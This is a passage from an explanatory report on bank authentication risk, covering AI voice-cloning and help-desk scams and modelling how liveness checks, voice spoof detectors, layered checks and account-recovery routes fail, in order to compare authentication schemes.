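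The bank transferred about €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the callers had cloned the lawyer's voice with AI. The sources said about €53 million had been recovered and about €36 million was missing, which together fall about €6 million short of the total. Molesini is not under investigation, and both banks declined to comment.

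The fraudsters deceived a person who had the authority to order payments, and he passed the order on through the normal channels. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they beat a biometric system. Stronger logins at Fideuram wouldn't have helped, because the people who made the transfers were authorized to make them. A call to the chief executive or the lawyer, on a number from the bank's own records, would probably have exposed the fraud. So would a rule that such requests count only if the chief executive signs them in the bank's own system. Involving a second person, here the finance director, adds little protection unless that person checks the request independently.

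Help desks face the same problem on a smaller scale every day. Their staff's job is to help people who have lost things, so they find it hard to refuse a caller who sounds upset and knows the customer's address.

Fraudsters also pretend to be the help desk. In October 2026 Dutch police arrested two suspects after finding about 170 victims and €380,000 in losses during three weeks of investigation. *Twee verdachten aangehouden in onderzoek naar nieuwe vorm van bankhelpdeskfraude* (Politie, 2026) describes dozens of AI-made recordings with different voices, banks and stories. A recording warned of suspicious activity and asked the victim to press 1, and after hold music a supposed bank employee came on the line. None of this required copying a particular person's voice. A customer who gets such a call can hang up and call the number on her bank card.

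A bank can protect its staff from persuasion by limiting what they can do. The help desk might start a recovery, but the software would register a new key only after the customer had entered a recovery code, approved the request from an old device or passed a new identity check, and a waiting period had ended. A customer who could do none of these would have to show her passport at a branch. A bank that has closed its branches could pay a post office to check it.

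## Adding up the risk of a whole scheme

Laboratories report how often one attempt gets past one component, but a bank needs to know how many accounts it will lose in a year and how many honest customers it will turn away. To estimate this, it has to make assumptions about how often attackers try, how rare they are and which checks they can avoid. These assumptions can affect the estimate more than the choice of product does.

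### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At FIDO's limit of 7% per type of attack, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 30% for five tries and 52% for ten. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) also use this formula to limit how many fingers a customer may enrol, because each extra finger gives a stranger another chance to match. A fingerprint reader with a false accept rate of 1 in 50,000 per finger can store five fingers before the combined rate reaches the limit of 1 in 10,000.

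Buyers should check what counts as a try, because FIDO's 7% and its five-try limit both refer to whole transactions, which may each include several pictures, while NIST limits failed attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. The table shows four made-up cases, each consistent with a laboratory test in which 7% of attempts passed:

| Assumption | One try | Five tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
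| Attempts are independent | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| Each mask always works or never does | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| The attacker learns, adding 3 points to his chance after each failure | 7% | 50% | 90% |
| Half the test phones let through 1% and half 13%, and the attacker picks a weak one | 13% | 50% | 75% |

The risk is lower than the simple formula's figures when masks keep failing, and higher when attackers learn from earlier attempts or choose conditions that favor them. Choice is a realistic concern because a remote attacker uses his own phone. Biometric Update reports that the type of phone significantly affected how well systems stopped attacks in the first round of US government liveness tests.

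A limit on attempts protects each account, but it doesn't protect the bank from an attacker who has pictures of many customers. If they try 1,000 accounts once each, with a 7% chance of success each time, they get into 70 on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Honest people refused for each attack stopped

Suppose a million people apply for accounts and 1,000 of them are impostors. The table applies the results that Biometric Update published for the three strongest liveness systems in the 2025 government rally. It assumes that every impostor uses the type of attack that each system handles worst, and that honest applicants pass as often as the rally's volunteers did.

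| System | Attacks missed | Honest people refused | Share of refusals that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (misses 1.7%, refuses 0.5%) | 17 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| Idemia (misses 3.3%, refuses 4.8%) | 33 | about 48,000 | 2% |
| Identy.io (misses 0%, refuses 6%) | 0 | about 60,000 | 1.6% |

Even with Paravision's figures, which come from pictures taken in advance, five of every six refused applicants are honest. With Idemia's figures, 49 of every 50 are.

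If a share π of applicants are impostors, and the system stops a share *T* of them and wrongly refuses a share *F* of everyone else, the share of refusals that are attacks is

π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies this formula to a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real items. If 1% of all items are fake, only about 48% of flagged items are fake. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) calculate that, with the same error rates, this share falls to 8.3% if 0.1% of interactions are attacks and to 0.9% if 0.01% are. They advise reporting a range because nobody knows the attack rate precisely. For Paravision's system, the share would range from 67% at an attack rate of 1% to 2% at 0.01%.

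The bank usually notices its losses from a missed attack, but much of the harm from a refusal falls on honest applicants. NIST notes that the risk of an authentication error is typically shared by several parties, including the customer. Refusals also affect some groups more than others. In the earlier government test, active systems refused people aged 46 and over about twice as often as younger people. If the older group made up 30% of applicants, it would account for about half of the refusals.

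A system can stop every attack and still fall short on usability. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that the two passive systems that stopped every attack in that test both missed the usability limit, the one from the vendor ID R&D on only one phone and the other on all three.

A bank can compare two products by counting the extra honest people refused for each extra attack stopped. Identy.io's system would refuse about 12,000 more honest people than Idemia's and stop 33 more attacks, or about 360 refusals per attack. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs at least 360 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If 1% of applicants were impostors, the ratio would be 36. A refusal costs much less if it leads to a second check instead of a closed application. With so many honest people refused for each attack stopped, staff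 should not treat a refused applicant as a suspect.

### How the assumed attack rate sets the threshold

Moving a product's threshold involves the same trade-off. The organisers of ASVspoof 5, the competition in detecting fake speech, expressed it as a cost:

cost = β × (share of live speakers rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

β = (cost of rejecting a live speaker / cost of accepting a fake) × (1 − π) / π

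Here π is the assumed share of fakes. Wang and colleagues set the two costs to 1 and 10 and π to 5%, so β is 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9. In *a-DCF*, Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) stress that such shares are the evaluator's assumption, not a property of the test data. According to *t-DCF* (2018), the costs may represent money, reputation or annoyed users, and may differ greatly between surveillance and online banking.

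If a detector's scores are log-likelihood ratios, the threshold that minimises expected loss is −log β. For β = 1.9 that is −0.64, so the detector rejects a recording only if a fake is at least 1.9 times as likely as a live speaker to produce it. The next table shows how the threshold changes for an invented detector with an equal error rate of 2.3%. Its scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 4, centred on 8 for live speech and −8 for fakes.

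| Assumed share of fakes | Threshold | Live speakers rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −4.6 | 0.08% | 20% |
| 5% | −0.64 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 7.7% | 0.5% |

A bank that expects very few fakes therefore minimises its costs by setting a threshold that accepts a fifth of them. This is sensible only until attackers notice. If fakes rose to 5% of 100,000 calls, the bank would accept about 990 of them at the old threshold, compared with about 165 at the threshold meant for a 5% rate. It might also be slow to react, because the fakes it accepts don't appear in its count of attacks. Setting the threshold for the highest plausible attack rate is safer than using last year's rate.

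The rule also fails if the scores are not real log-likelihood ratios, which is why the best entry in the open detector contest did so badly at the preset threshold of −0.64. Wang and colleagues report that its scores all lay between 0 and 1, so every score was above the threshold.

The assumed rate can even reverse the ranking of two products. The weights of 1.58, 0.16 and 0.84 in the contest for complete systems came from assuming 94.05% customers, 0.95% other live speakers and 5% fakes. If only 0.1% were fakes and customers made up the difference, the weights would be 9.4, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose two systems each accept 1% of other speakers:

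| System | Cost if 5% are fakes | Cost if 0.1% are fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 2% of customers, accepts 4% of fakes | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Rejects 0.5% of customers, accepts 20% of fakes | 0.18 | 0.08 |

### Several ways into one account

An attacker who can choose between routes takes the easiest one. Suppose a remote impostor has a 0.01% chance of getting past a passkey login and a 7% chance of passing the selfie check for account recovery. He will ignore the login and claim to have lost his phone. If he tries both, his chance is 7.01%, and even a perfect login would reduce it only to 7%.

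The recovery route also exposes customers who never use it, because an impostor can request recovery for any account.

The bank can reduce this risk by adding conditions to the recovery route. If it adds a three-day wait and the customer misses the warning 6.4% of the time, as in the earlier example, the impostor's chance falls from 7% to about 0.45%. This assumes that the impostor can't intercept the warning and that the customer can easily stop the request.

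### When layers multiply

Multiplying 7% by 6.4% is valid if the customer is equally likely to miss the warning whether or not the selfie was convincing. That seems reasonable, because the two events are largely unrelated. Results from checks that examine the same fake are more closely related. Shim and colleagues note that an older measure for voice systems assumes that the matcher and the spoofed-speech detector decide independently within each class of caller.

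If two checks with pass rates *p* and *q* may not be independent, the chance of passing both can lie anywhere between *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *p* and *q*. In the Hong Kong voice experiments, the matcher accepted up to 83% of clones and the detector accepted about 25% of unfamiliar ones. Multiplying these rates gives 21%, but the true figure could be between 8% and 25%. The uncertainty is proportionally much greater for stronger checks. Two checks that each let through 7% of attacks could together let through anything from 0% to 7%, so the usual answer of 0.5% depends almost entirely on assuming independence.

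Multiplying the error rates of separate checks can badly understate the risk, as document checks show. In the government rally, Incode's system accepted about 14% of fake documents, and Biometric Update judged none of the seven systems robust. A forger who puts his own portrait on a fake document passes both the liveness check and the face match, because he is a living person who matches the portrait. His chance of getting through is therefore about 14%. If the liveness check misses 1.7% of attacks, multiplying the two rates would give only 0.2%, about 60 times too low. At account recovery, the bank can prevent this by also comparing the selfie with the customer's original enrolment.

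An attacker who compromises one device can also defeat several checks at once, biometric or not. If a bank asks for a passkey, a texted code and a click on an emailed link, the customer may use the same phone for all three. Malware on that phone could read the code, open the email and perhaps misuse the passkey.

Every added layer may also reject more honest people. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a combination of AI-image detectors with one of those detectors alone. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alerts are correct and 13% of the combination's are, because the combination raises 9.4 times as many false alarms.

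### Five schemes compared

In the table below, M marks a published measurement and R marks reasoning, including calculations from assumed figures. The last two rows assume that 5% of keys are lost each year and that losing one key does not change the chance of losing the other.

| Scheme | How often a remote impostor with a good copy gets in | Honest people refused or sent elsewhere | Easiest way in |
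|---|---|---|---|
| Voice alone | M: 43% to 83% with no detector. R: 11% to 21% if a detector meets an unfamiliar clone | M: 0.8% to 25%, by the detector | R: a clone from new software |
| Selfie matched on a server | R: nearly always | M: over half, in 3 of 16 systems tested | R: a good picture of the customer |
| Selfie with liveness and injection detection | M: 0% to 3.3% of displayed copies, for the three strongest systems. Injected copies: no published rate | M: 0.5% to 6%, for the same systems | R: a fake that bypasses the camera |
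| Passkey with selfie recovery | R: as often as with the selfie | R: 250 to 3,000 a year per million customers, at recovery | R: the recovery selfie |
| Passkey with a second key and in-person recovery | R: almost never | R: about 2,500 branch visits a year per million customers | R: a stolen device and its PIN, or deceived branch staff |

The measured values come from different tests with different attacks, so small differences between rows mean little, but the large ones have clear causes. A server that only matches selfies should accept a perfect copy about as often as it accepts the customer, however rarely it confuses one person with another. The last row is "almost never" because a passkey's signature doesn't use the face.

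The lack of a success rate for injected copies affects two of the five schemes. FIDO's laboratories only check that the vendor has documented its defences against injection, and the European test gives only a pass or a fail. A bank therefore has to assume a rate. If half of 1,000 attacks used injected copies and 10% of those succeeded, a system that misses 1.7% of displayed copies would let in about 59 impostors, compared with 17 if all the copies were displayed.

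Even a measured rate doesn't show how much fraud a check prevents, because some attacks would fail without it. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing the results with those of a group without the check. If 90% of attacks fail with the check and 40% fail without it, the check accounts for only 50 percentage points. They also count an attack as prevented only if the harmful action never happens, so an alert after the money has gone doesn't count.

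The choice between the last two schemes depends on both the number of attacks and their success rate. Suppose 80% of a bank's million customers can register a second device they already own, and the bank buys $30 security keys for the rest, for a total of $6 million. If the bank faces 1,000 recovery attacks a year, 3.3% of them succeed and each success costs $2,000, selfie recovery loses $66,000 a year. The keys would then be hard to justify on fraud losses alone. But attackers can easily repeat injection attacks, and if there were 100,000 a year and 10% succeeded, the bank would lose $20 million.
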